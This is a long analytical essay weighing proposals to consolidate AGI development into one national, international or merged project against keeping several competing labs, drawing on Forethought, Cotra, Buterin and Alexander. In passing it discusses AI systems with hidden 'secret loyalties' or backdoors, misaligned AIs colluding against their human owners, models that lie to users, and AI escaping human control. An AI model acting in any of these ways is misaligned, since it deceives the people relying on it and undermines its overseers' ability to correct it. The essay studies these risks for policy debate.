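# The Case Against Consolidating AGI Development into One Project

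## Proposals to build AGI in a single project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build it. They are called frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models. At present the labs compete, and each decides for itself, within the law, what to train and when to release it. Some people favour consolidation, which means bringing frontier AI development into one project by merger, nationalisation or treaty. Opponents fear this would lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others and existing institutions can no longer limit or reverse that control.

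Supporters of consolidation usually give three reasons. A single developer would not have to cut safety work to stay ahead of a rival. Fewer sets of models would need protection from thieves and foreign governments. Safety researchers who now work for separate companies could study the same models and share what they learn. Critics dispute at least the first two reasons.

The proposals do not all define AGI the same way. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body that advises Congress, used the term for systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a research note that includes a draft treaty, adds the requirement that the AI do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts can. The definition could have legal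 force, because the draft treaty's interim rules would lapse by 2045 or five years after AGI arrives, whichever comes first. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when AGI had arrived. Most of these authors also expect a project that reached AGI to go on to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person or human organisation.

Consolidation could take three forms. A government could run a national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Several governments could set up an international body modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. Or the companies developing AGI could merge.

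### A national project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US government owned it, the army ran it, and private firms worked for it under contract. In November 2024 the commission asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the report, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

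The commissioners asked that Congress give the executive branch the power and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also asked that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The USCC named no owner for the resulting AI and no body to govern the programme. Contracts alone would leave the labs private and probably still competing, since the recommendation refers to companies in the plural. Despite the name, this looks more like a very large procurement programme than a single project. Its stated purpose is to win a race, which also fits badly with the hope that consolidation would end racing. The AI advice in the commission's November 2026 report, as summarised in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), concerns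 Chinese technology. The commissioners wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses. (Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify them.) They also wanted exporters of advanced chips to certify that sales to China would not use up manufacturing capacity that the US needs.

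The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) made a much stronger proposal in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". Part of his evidence is a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, under which regulators could step in once a model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is harsh, because the threshold is for emergency government powers, and other laws against killing people would still apply below it. His other evidence is harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and he still works there. If the people building a technology say this about it, it is fair to ask, as Ackerman does, why private companies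 should own it.

Under nationalisation, the state would own the labs. The government of the day would in practice choose who ran them, unless Congress legislated otherwise. State ownership would not necessarily produce a single project, because a government could own OpenAI and Anthropic and still run them as separate organisations with separate managers, much as some countries have owned several competing banks.

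Partial government ownership is even further from consolidation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that President Trump said in June 2026 that the US government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump called the idea a "partnership", and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed something similar days earlier. The companies would keep their own managers and continue to compete, with the government as a common shareholder.

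### An international body

European states founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone. Its member states fund and govern it together. Haydn Belfield (2024) makes a similar point about the cost of frontier AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a training run in 2030 could take 10,000 times as many. That could require a data centre that draws five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people, and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that scale, only the richest companies and states could stay at the frontier. Belfield thinks the realistic choice is then between projects run by Big Tech, projects run by single nations, and a joint project.

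Belfield prefers the joint project, which he calls a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. The United States and its allies would run it with companies, carrying out frontier training runs at shared, heavily secured sites. It would begin with a pilot, grow as the pilot gave results, absorb the remaining projects, including the private labs that began as partners, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. States would join largely to get access to advanced chips. Belfield claims that such a project would be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than the alternatives.

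Belfield acknowledges that his argument depends heavily on computing power remaining the main source of progress. His scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train large models across many scattered sites.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) works out an international project in much more detail. It takes Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, as its model rather than the Manhattan Project or CERN. It does so because Intelsat was a commercial venture and people will probably use AGI mostly for commerce. The core idea of the proposal is that other countries should have real influence over a small number of decisions while the US makes the rest.

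The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later, China included. Votes would follow shares, which the draft treaty divides up like this:

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members | 15% |
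| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| On sale to later members and to companies (companies get no votes) | 23% |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could pass them alone, and no coalition could outvote it on any decision. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include which lab gets the contract, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and what limits to put on the values that developers train into it (for instance, the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person). If votes matched the shares in the table, the US and all eight other founders together would hold 67%, just over the two-thirds needed. One version of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree.

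The project would own the models and all the intellectual property, and would hire one or more companies to develop them. A lab without a contract could keep working on smaller models. Above 10^27 operations, it would need the project's approval, and it would have to accept oversight to check that it was not giving its AI the ability to automate a meaningful share of AI research. Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each country would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. Forethought concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches, and suggests that each founding country could instead own some of the chips and be free to destroy them.

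The plan would create a real monopoly, and the note openly argues for one. A developer without competitors could slow down at the most dangerous moment, even if only for a few months, and could hold back the uses of AI with the most military value. For American readers, the note adds that the plan would let their country "entrench its dominance in AI". The argument for including allies is that each would fear being shut out and so would insist on checks. That seems plausible for major decisions, but it is less reassuring for ordinary ones, where the allies have no votes that count.

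A companion note in the series argues that, after a large enough intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI), the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Forethought takes this as a reason to put a coalition of democracies in charge. An opponent of consolidation could accept the same premise and conclude that nobody should build the project. Forethought is itself unsure, and lists concentration of power among its main hesitations, along with bureaucracy and bad decisions. It describes the series as work in progress that it does not plan to continue. The note's author has also become more hesitant since writing it, because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to make AI safe.

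### A merger of labs, and Altman's three endgames

Companies could also combine without a government taking them over. OpenAI has come near this idea more than once. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. In November 2023, its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Before he returned, the board offered his job to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and proposed talks about merging the two companies. Amodei declined both, according to Reuters' reporting as recounted in *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

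In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that a single project was one of three ways the development of superintelligence might end. The Information reported the talk in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, citing two unnamed people who knew what he had said. Other outlets repeated that account, so their reports don't make it more reliable.

One endgame was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. The labs would remain separate, and the inspectors would enforce common safety standards on all of them. Altman favoured this option and had publicly argued for something similar in May 2023.

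Another proposal was the "Demis plan", which Altman named after Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder who proposed a CERN for AI about ten years ago. In Altman's version, the big labs would either merge into one entity or remain separate companies and do their research through it, and the entity would supply new models to cooperating countries. This goes further than what Hassabis has pushed for lately, an industry body that would regulate its own members. The reported outline leaves open who would own the entity and who would sit on its board.

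The "Eliezer plan" is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI. In this plan, the first company to build AI that can improve itself becomes so rich that it can deprive every other developer of computing power, or in Altman's phrase "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train AI). Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an example of the kind of drastic action that might be needed to stop others from building a dangerous AI, but wrote that he was not recommending it. Altman said of the plan, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," when he described it to staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Some employees took the name as a dig at Anthropic, where Yudkowsky has old connections.

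The merger and the Eliezer plan start very differently, but 新智元 points out that both leave only one place in the world able to build the strongest AI. Rivals agree to this in one case and lose in the other. The agreement might at least come with rules, but it will not much reassure anyone who objects to the monopoly.

Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to promote. The Chinese financial journalist 龙 reports in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路* that he also said OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors in the meantime. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public. The competition and the planned share sales make an early merger unlikely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by the end of November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were publicly asking the labs to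 agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would require several labs to exist.

### Who objects

The proposals differ so much that no single objection applies equally to all of them. Objections to monopoly, for example, apply fully to Forethought's plan but hardly at all to the commission's contracts, and objections to state power apply to Ackerman's proposal but not to a private merger.

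Some critics object to government control of any kind. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer says that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth.

Others care more about the number of owners than about whether they are public or private. They want several independent labs, each strong enough to expose or resist the others, and many of them would let those labs keep their models secret. Supporters of open models object to that secrecy and want the weights released publicly. They think a handful of closed companies with a friendly government is nearly as bad as a single company, because the government can still pick the winners. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people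 to build defences, for example against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, that work whichever lab is ahead and do not require anyone to trust it.

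## Whether several independent labs check power better than one

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would change if a single project replaced the competing Western labs. They mainly mean American labs, and their argument is the same whether the labs merge or the government shuts down all but the leader. About a year later, Forethought published its plan for an international monopoly, and the two support different conclusions.

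Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident about whether centralising would be good or bad, which they call "very unclear". Their best guess, which they describe as very uncertain, is that it is "probably net bad, because of risks from power concentration". They think how well a project is governed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

### What a merger would remove

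Customers who dislike one lab's model or its price can currently switch to another that is nearly as good. If the leading labs merged, customers would lose that option, and the single project could raise its prices. In the discussion below Davidson and Hadshar's note, one reader pointed out that a monopolist would still want to earn money by selling access. Hadshar replied that a monopolist could sell weaker models at a high mark-up and keep the best ones for itself to entrench its position.

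Consolidation would leave employees with no alternative employer for frontier work. Today, a researcher who thinks her lab is hiding a danger can resign and join a competitor. With one project, resigning would mean giving up frontier work, and the project could hold down wages because nobody else would be bidding for the same people.

Rival labs have the expertise to find faults in a leader's models and a commercial reason to publicize any they find. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases that make an AI serve its developers or some small group. Such an AI might give subtly slanted advice or contain a backdoor. With one project, few people outside it would know enough to notice. They concede in a footnote that competition could also help people plotting to gain power, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping internal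 checks.

Finally, consolidation would make the government somewhat less independent of the developer it oversees. In October 2026, The Information reported that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. If the state owned the only developer, the inspectors and the managers would answer to the same president. A merger of private labs would not put both under the president, but Hadshar and Davidson expect any single project to work very closely with the government, which would no longer have to divide its limited attention among several labs.

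A well-designed project could replace some of these checks by letting many companies sell products based on its models, publishing its risk analyses, and accepting a ban on political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson object that a powerful project could reverse such policies, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep its customers to survive. They had seen no plan that explained what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power. Forethought later proposed two-thirds votes and kill switches to address this. These might work early on, but it is hard to know whether anyone would dare to use a kill switch against a project that already ran much of the economy and the military.

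Some opponents object even to a project with good leaders. They argue that everyone else would depend on those leaders' goodwill, and that leaders who no longer need anyone's cooperation lose much of the pressure that keeps ordinary people decent. The job would also attract people who want power. *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, similarly argues that the United States has lasted 250 years because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints. It also warns against giving up freedom just because a threat is real, citing the McCarthy period, when there were real Soviet spies but the measures taken against them still look like a mistake.

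Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a classified, military-led project would destroy public trust in AI. Their example is nuclear power, which they say caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but which the public still associates with bombs. The comparison is only partly fair, since accidents abroad also frightened people. Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief AI officer, still want a huge government programme, but a public, civilian one like Apollo. Apollo cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, at 0.4% of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today.

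### Would one project reduce racing?

Supporters of consolidation reply that a lab without rivals has no reason to cut corners. Forethought accepts that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other. Regulators can restrain several companies without merging them. Competition can also lead to a "race to the top" on safety, if labs publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals or customers prefer models they can trust.

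The evidence for a race to the top is weak. One reader of the note said he had seen no such race in 2024, when most of the safety policies that labs published were feeble and some labs had none. The following year, he added that companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers, himself included, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson, who co-wrote the note, agreed that this counted somewhat against his view and said that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought that two were probably better than six.

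Regulation might do more than customers can. The same reader objected that effective rules would need a central body to decide who may train which models, which would itself amount to centralisation. Davidson answered that he uses the word only for a single project doing all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Labs under one strict regulator would still be separate, and each could expose the others. That seems right, but it depends on having such a regulator. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, due around the end of 2026. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径* (2026), they were still arguing in October over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

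The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling all the American chips in one project gave the US a longer lead, the US could slow down at the dangerous moment and still stay ahead. But China might respond by merging its own labs, or by trying to slow the American project down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

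Chessen and Martell likewise fear that a Manhattan Project would start a militarised race, and they doubt that the US would win it. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of electricity and construction, and China is good at providing both. It planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and has been adding generating capacity about five times as fast as the US.

A merged project might not be faster. It would have more chips but probably more bureaucracy, and to keep up with the best of several labs it would need managers as good as that lab's. One reader compared it to fusion research, where, he said, a single reactor design took most of the government money for half a century while better designs may have gone unexplored. Others in the discussion thought that fusion had simply been too hard at the time. A slower project might be a good thing if the extra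 time went into safety. A single project would also be easier to stop, as Hadshar agreed, because fewer people would have to be persuaded. This is an advantage of consolidation only if the people in charge want to stop.

### Would one project be harder to rob?

Several labs give thieves more software, buildings and staff to target than one lab does. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model weights. If they divide their effort among three labs, their chance might fall to 33% at each, but their chance of succeeding at least once would be 70%. If the three labs have equally good models, the hackers need to steal from only one of them.

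Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would also provoke more determined attacks, and sooner, before the project had its defences in place. The merged project could have more people who might leak secrets, too. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 such people, while a government project meant to beat China might hire 1,000.

Another reader objected that this compares a more advanced project with less advanced labs. He argued that at the same level of capability, the weights are worth the same to a thief, and the merged project would guard them better. Hadshar replied that the merger itself would convince China that AGI mattered more than anything else and that the US wanted to dominate. This is plausible, though it assumes that China would not reach the same conclusion from seeing what the models can do.

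Hadshar's question is whether several labs could be secure enough, even if one would be more secure. She guessed that the US government could protect two to five projects at "SL4 and maybe SL5", the top two of five security levels. A lab at SL5 should be able to resist a determined attack by the most capable states. She did not estimate the cost, and the note says that its authors are not security experts.

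The labs' current security may be poor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major labs say China has probably penetrated them already and could take what it wanted. A single project would probably be more secure, particularly against terrorists and smaller states. The advantage is less certain against China, which has the skill to get past good defences and would have more reason to target a single project.

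### One bad lab or one good lab

In the longest exchange under the note, which concerned accidents, a reader compared each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. He thought that destroying humanity is easier than defending it, so one dangerous AI could do more harm than several safe ones could prevent, and the best policy is to make as few attempts as possible. Davidson replied that one good lab might save the rest, for instance by finding a reliable way to make AI safe and sharing it. Hadshar added that she worried more about a dangerous AI if it was the only powerful one than if safe ones existed alongside it.

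The numbers below illustrate the disagreement and are not estimates. Suppose each lab independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 40% chance of finding a workable safety method. With four labs, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and the chance that at least one lab finds a safety method rises to 87% (1 − 0.6⁴).

To combine the two figures, assume that a method arrives before any disaster and removes the risk for every lab that uses it.

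| | One lab | Four labs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster without any safety method | 10% | 34% |
| Chance that at least one lab finds a method | 40% | 87% |
| Chance of a disaster if each lab uses only its own method | 6% | 22% |
| Chance of a disaster if every lab adopts any method found | 6% | 4.5% |

Four labs are slightly safer than one if they share what they find, and much more dangerous if they don't. With these numbers, four labs would be safer than one only if, about nine times in ten, the other labs adopted what one of them discovered.

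A good safety method could be valuable intellectual property, and the reader who proposed the urn doubted that companies would share it with competitors. A lab might also refuse to use a method that made its models slower or more expensive. Davidson thought that sharing would fit many companies' stated missions, and that one working example would leave the others without an excuse. Even without sharing, a lab with a trustworthy AI could use it to test whether other labs' AIs were safe.

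The figures also assume that the labs fail and succeed independently, but labs train their models in broadly similar ways. If a flaw in a common method made all four fail together, the risk of disaster would fall from 34% towards 10%. But if they also shared blind spots in research, the chance of finding a safety method would fall from 87% towards 40%. With perfect correlation, both probabilities would be the same for four labs as for one. Sharing a safety method also makes the labs more alike, so a hidden flaw in it would affect all of them.

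None of these figures includes the danger of concentrated power, which is the main reason for wanting several labs. How much that danger matters depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe below 10% for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A reader who thought it much more likely said he would rather have almost any group of humans in charge than lose control altogether. Hadshar answered that a single project might still increase the risk of losing control by intensifying the race with China, and that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The technologist Ramez Naam, who wants many competing AIs, says in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider if he believed a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

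### Would the labs stay level?

Several labs can check one another only while their models are roughly equal. In June 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. She argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that their models might not stay roughly equal through an intelligence explosion, because a gap of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in ability. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

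If one lab gained a decisive lead, the other labs' AIs might be useless as a defence. The police and the army would have to rely on the leader's AI for protection against that same AI. The leading company could also keep its best models to itself and use them to design weapons. A decisive lead could therefore produce a single project without the votes and inspections that a negotiated merger might include.

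Cotra does not think keeping the labs level is a good solution, because it would be hard to arrange and a tight race leaves less time for safety work. She prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. Someone outside the company would have to verify that it followed both rules. A drawback of the first rule is that it would spread dangerous abilities as soon as a lab had them.

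Forethought suggests a similar but more gradual approach. The leader would have to give competitors cheap access to nearly its best models, and sell them the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. Hadshar and Davidson believe these measures could make a decisive lead very unlikely if governments carried them out well. They also doubt that rising costs will drive out all but one lab. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. This would not help in Cotra's scenario, where the leader pulls ahead too fast for the market to matter.

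### A handful of labs, or one shared base

Even if no lab pulls ahead, there are very few of them. Kokotajlo pointed out to Rodriguez that one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, would amount to about ten minds deciding almost everything. The companies could also collude. Cotra fears that if all of their AIs were misaligned, the AIs might cooperate against their human owners, even across national borders and with different goals. Naam accepts that several closed labs are not ideal, but considers them much less risky than one, and sees open weights as a further check. Four labs are better than one, but nearly everyone would still be outside them.

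Hadshar and Davidson's note offers a compromise in which a single project would do all the pre-training and the tests for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them. The central project could not sell to the public or spend money on lobbying. Western labs would no longer race to train larger models, but customers would still have a choice. Belfield's allied partnership, by contrast, would eventually absorb the private labs.

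The weak point is that every company would depend on the same project for its models, so a secret loyalty put in during pre-training could end up in all of their products. The project would also build AI agents to help with its own research, so it would have the most capable AI before anyone else. The limits on the project would hold only if outsiders watched it closely, which the authors say needs more work. A reader mentioned an alternative from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition would develop several AGIs in step, each on its own computers. This would keep independent labs while coordinating their pace.

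### Altman's case against a single superintelligence

Sam Altman has recently become a prominent opponent of concentrated control over AI. In August 2026 he warned against trading "a lot of liberty for safety", which Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in…*, interpreted as aimed at Altman's rival Dario Amodei. In September he named concentrated power and the loss of control over AI as the two main dangers, according to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*.

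Altman gave his reasons in October in a podcast episode, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). He said he would much rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion (Parekh, 2026, *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future, as Anthropic Goes Public*). He thinks society is robust because many people keep one another in check, and he hopes that many AIs could do the same. He once expected AI to develop into one centralised mind, but now finds teams of competing and cooperating AIs more promising.

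Altman's argument is about the number of AIs, not the number of companies that control them. A trillion AIs could all come from OpenAI, whose published rules let customers direct its models only within limits that OpenAI sets. Those AIs could all share the same limits and the same mistakes. A trillion AIs would give society the checks he describes only if many of them had independent developers, or if users could change them much more freely.

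Altman also has a commercial interest, because a single superintelligence would be bad for OpenAI if someone else built it. Anthropic had filed to go public in the same week as the podcast. In his talk to employees on the three endgames that month, Altman had also insisted that OpenAI keep competing. *All Watched Over* reaches a similar conclusion and came out of a conversation with Altman, though its author says the views are his own. Hadshar and Davidson, who had no lab to promote, had made much of the same case two years earlier.

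## Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive and decentralized technology

Vitalik Buterin also fears concentrated power, but he does not expect competition between labs to prevent it for long. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he gave the name d/acc to his programme of building defences first. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or "differential", meaning that some kinds of technology should advance faster than others. The name plays on e/acc (effective accelerationism), the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible.

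Buterin published the essay ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. OpenAI had set up the board as a check on a company that might build something dangerous. In Buterin's view, the board turned out to be five unaccountable people who acted on secret information and would not explain themselves. He complained that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

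### How a few people could run a country

Dictators have always needed a lot of help because they cannot watch everyone. The local officials they rely on may be lazy or sympathetic to opponents, and opponents can usually find a distant place to regroup. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Modern transport removed much of this protection in the twentieth century. He thinks AI could remove the rest, because rulers would no longer be limited by how much they can pay attention to. When he wrote, OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees. Buterin fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, keep control of a whole country.

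Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Buterin credits those who refused with preventing nuclear wars, allowing the Berlin Wall to open and saving lives during the Holocaust. An army of robots would not refuse, and its commander would not have to persuade anyone that a war was just. He concludes that a totalitarian government with enough AI might stay in power forever.

The comparison with OpenAI is loose, since serving customers who want a product is much easier than ruling people who resist. But the argument only requires that rulers need far fewer willing helpers than before. It applies to governments as well as companies, and it would hold even if AI always did exactly what its owners told it to.

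### Building defences first

Buterin argues that free government survives more easily where attacking is hard. His main example is Switzerland, which gives much power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum. He thinks it could keep this system partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. This is weak evidence, since Afghanistan is also mountainous but does not have a free government, and Denmark has one despite being flat.

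Buterin argues more convincingly about punishment. Groups without a strong leader find it hard to agree on whom to punish and easily turn into mobs, so even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. Buterin had seen a small case of this in Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects related to Ethereum. He proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. Good defences make some of these decisions unnecessary. A government that can produce vaccines quickly has less reason to confine people, and if computers are secure, there are fewer hackers to pursue.

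He divides defences into four kinds:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster or a war. Starlink's satellites, for instance, kept Ukraine connected to the internet after Russia invaded.
- Biological defence makes it harder for diseases to spread. Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped to create, has paid for research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air.
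- Cyber defence covers attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is. With a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, someone can prove that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is.
- Information defence deals with fraud and falsehood, where people often disagree about who the attacker is. Community Notes, on the social network X, attaches corrections to posts if users from across the political spectrum find them helpful.

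Not all of these technologies are decentralized. Starlink protects Ukraine from Russian missiles, but one company owns it, so Ukraine still depends on the owner's decisions. Buterin also concedes that some technologies help both attackers and defenders. AI is an obvious example, because a model that can find security flaws for people who want to fix them can also find those flaws for thieves.

Unlike much of e/acc, Buterin does not think companies will build enough defences just by pursuing profit, and he is willing to accept some government intervention. He also asks whether e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology amounts to betting everything on America remaining both good and dominant.

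### What his polls found

In November 2023, Buterin ran polls on three social media platforms. He asked whether people would rather see one organisation monopolise highly advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. On each platform, he ran separate polls with a corporation, a government and a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

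Buterin acknowledges that the polls were small but thinks the uniform results make up for this. They do not, because all nine polls drew on his own followers. People who follow a co-founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to be interested in cryptocurrency, which appeals to many of them because no central authority controls it. A larger poll of his followers would have the same bias. The voters also chose to take part, and some may have voted on more than one platform.

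The polls also offered a narrow choice. Respondents could not vote for several competing labs, which was the actual situation at the time, so the polls show that they disliked monopoly but not that they wanted many labs. A ten-year delay would also need someone powerful enough to enforce it everywhere, which the question did not mention.

### Doubts about a consortium and about many labs

Buterin says that many people who worry about AI end up proposing something close to a world government. He thought one such proposal, a "multinational AGI consortium" (MAGIC), would have "a natural path to becoming a de-facto minimal world government" if it built superintelligence. Forethought later said nearly the same of the first project to build AGI. Buterin's main practical objection is that people do not trust any particular system of governance with that much power. He also warns that restricting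 AI to a few developers could reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

The usual alternative is what Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", in which many companies and people build many AIs and none becomes much stronger than the rest. He finds this interesting but worries that it is "an inherently unstable equilibrium". His doubts come partly from running Ethereum, which relies on several competing programs so that a fault in one should not bring down the whole network. One of them, Prysm, once had a share of more than 70%, and it took a deliberate effort to bring it below 45%. Superintelligent AI would be harder to keep in balance, because the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead very quickly, as Cotra also fears. He says that no force can restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than humans. Even if the AIs remained equal, people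 might end up as their pets.

Besides defending the existence of many labs, Buterin proposes that humans approach superintelligence by gradually merging with AI. Developers would begin with tools that leave people in charge of each step, such as drawing software in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually, people might upload their minds to computers. Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work because the interfaces could read and write people's thoughts.

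Buterin's essay is least convincing on brain interfaces. Nobody has built one that would let an ordinary person keep up with a superintelligent AI, and AI is improving much faster than brain implants. Buterin admits that the defences on his list do not by themselves deal with superintelligence. He also asks whether people might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, combined with compulsory open source for whatever remained legal.

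In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the harm it does. If that was not enough, he favoured a "soft pause", in which the world could cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use them to switch off only a rival's. These bodies could stop AI but not build it, so they would be less worth capturing than a consortium that builds AI. In *Balance of Power* (December 2025), he applied the same thinking to governments, companies and mobs, and presented d/acc as a way to make a world with many centres of power safer.

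### Plan C

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Buterin has admired since he was a teenager, is more willing to rely on a few trusted labs. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause in AI development, hopefully lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. He takes the name from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Plan C is what Alexander would do if nobody could arrange a pause in time:

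1. The leading companies that take safety seriously agree to pause together.
2. They pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest less careful company allows. This might be two months or six.
3. They "burn the lead" by using AIs on the brink of superintelligence to research alignment.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, at the last moment before a less careful company can release its own.

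Buterin's (2026) four-step summary of the plan, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, adds a first step in which the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead as much as possible. That is a reasonable inference, because Alexander says the plan works better the further ahead those companies are. But the summary leaves out that Alexander wants to try for a global pause first.

Alexander calls Plan C dangerous but defends it because a race may continue whatever careful people do. If it does, he would rather have them in front, with time to spare and good alignment teams. He objects to a position he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which holds that careful companies must stop even if others carry on and that their worried employees must quit. If they did this and no global pause followed, the race would go on without them. Waiting until the last moment to do alignment research would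 also give researchers much more capable AIs to help them.

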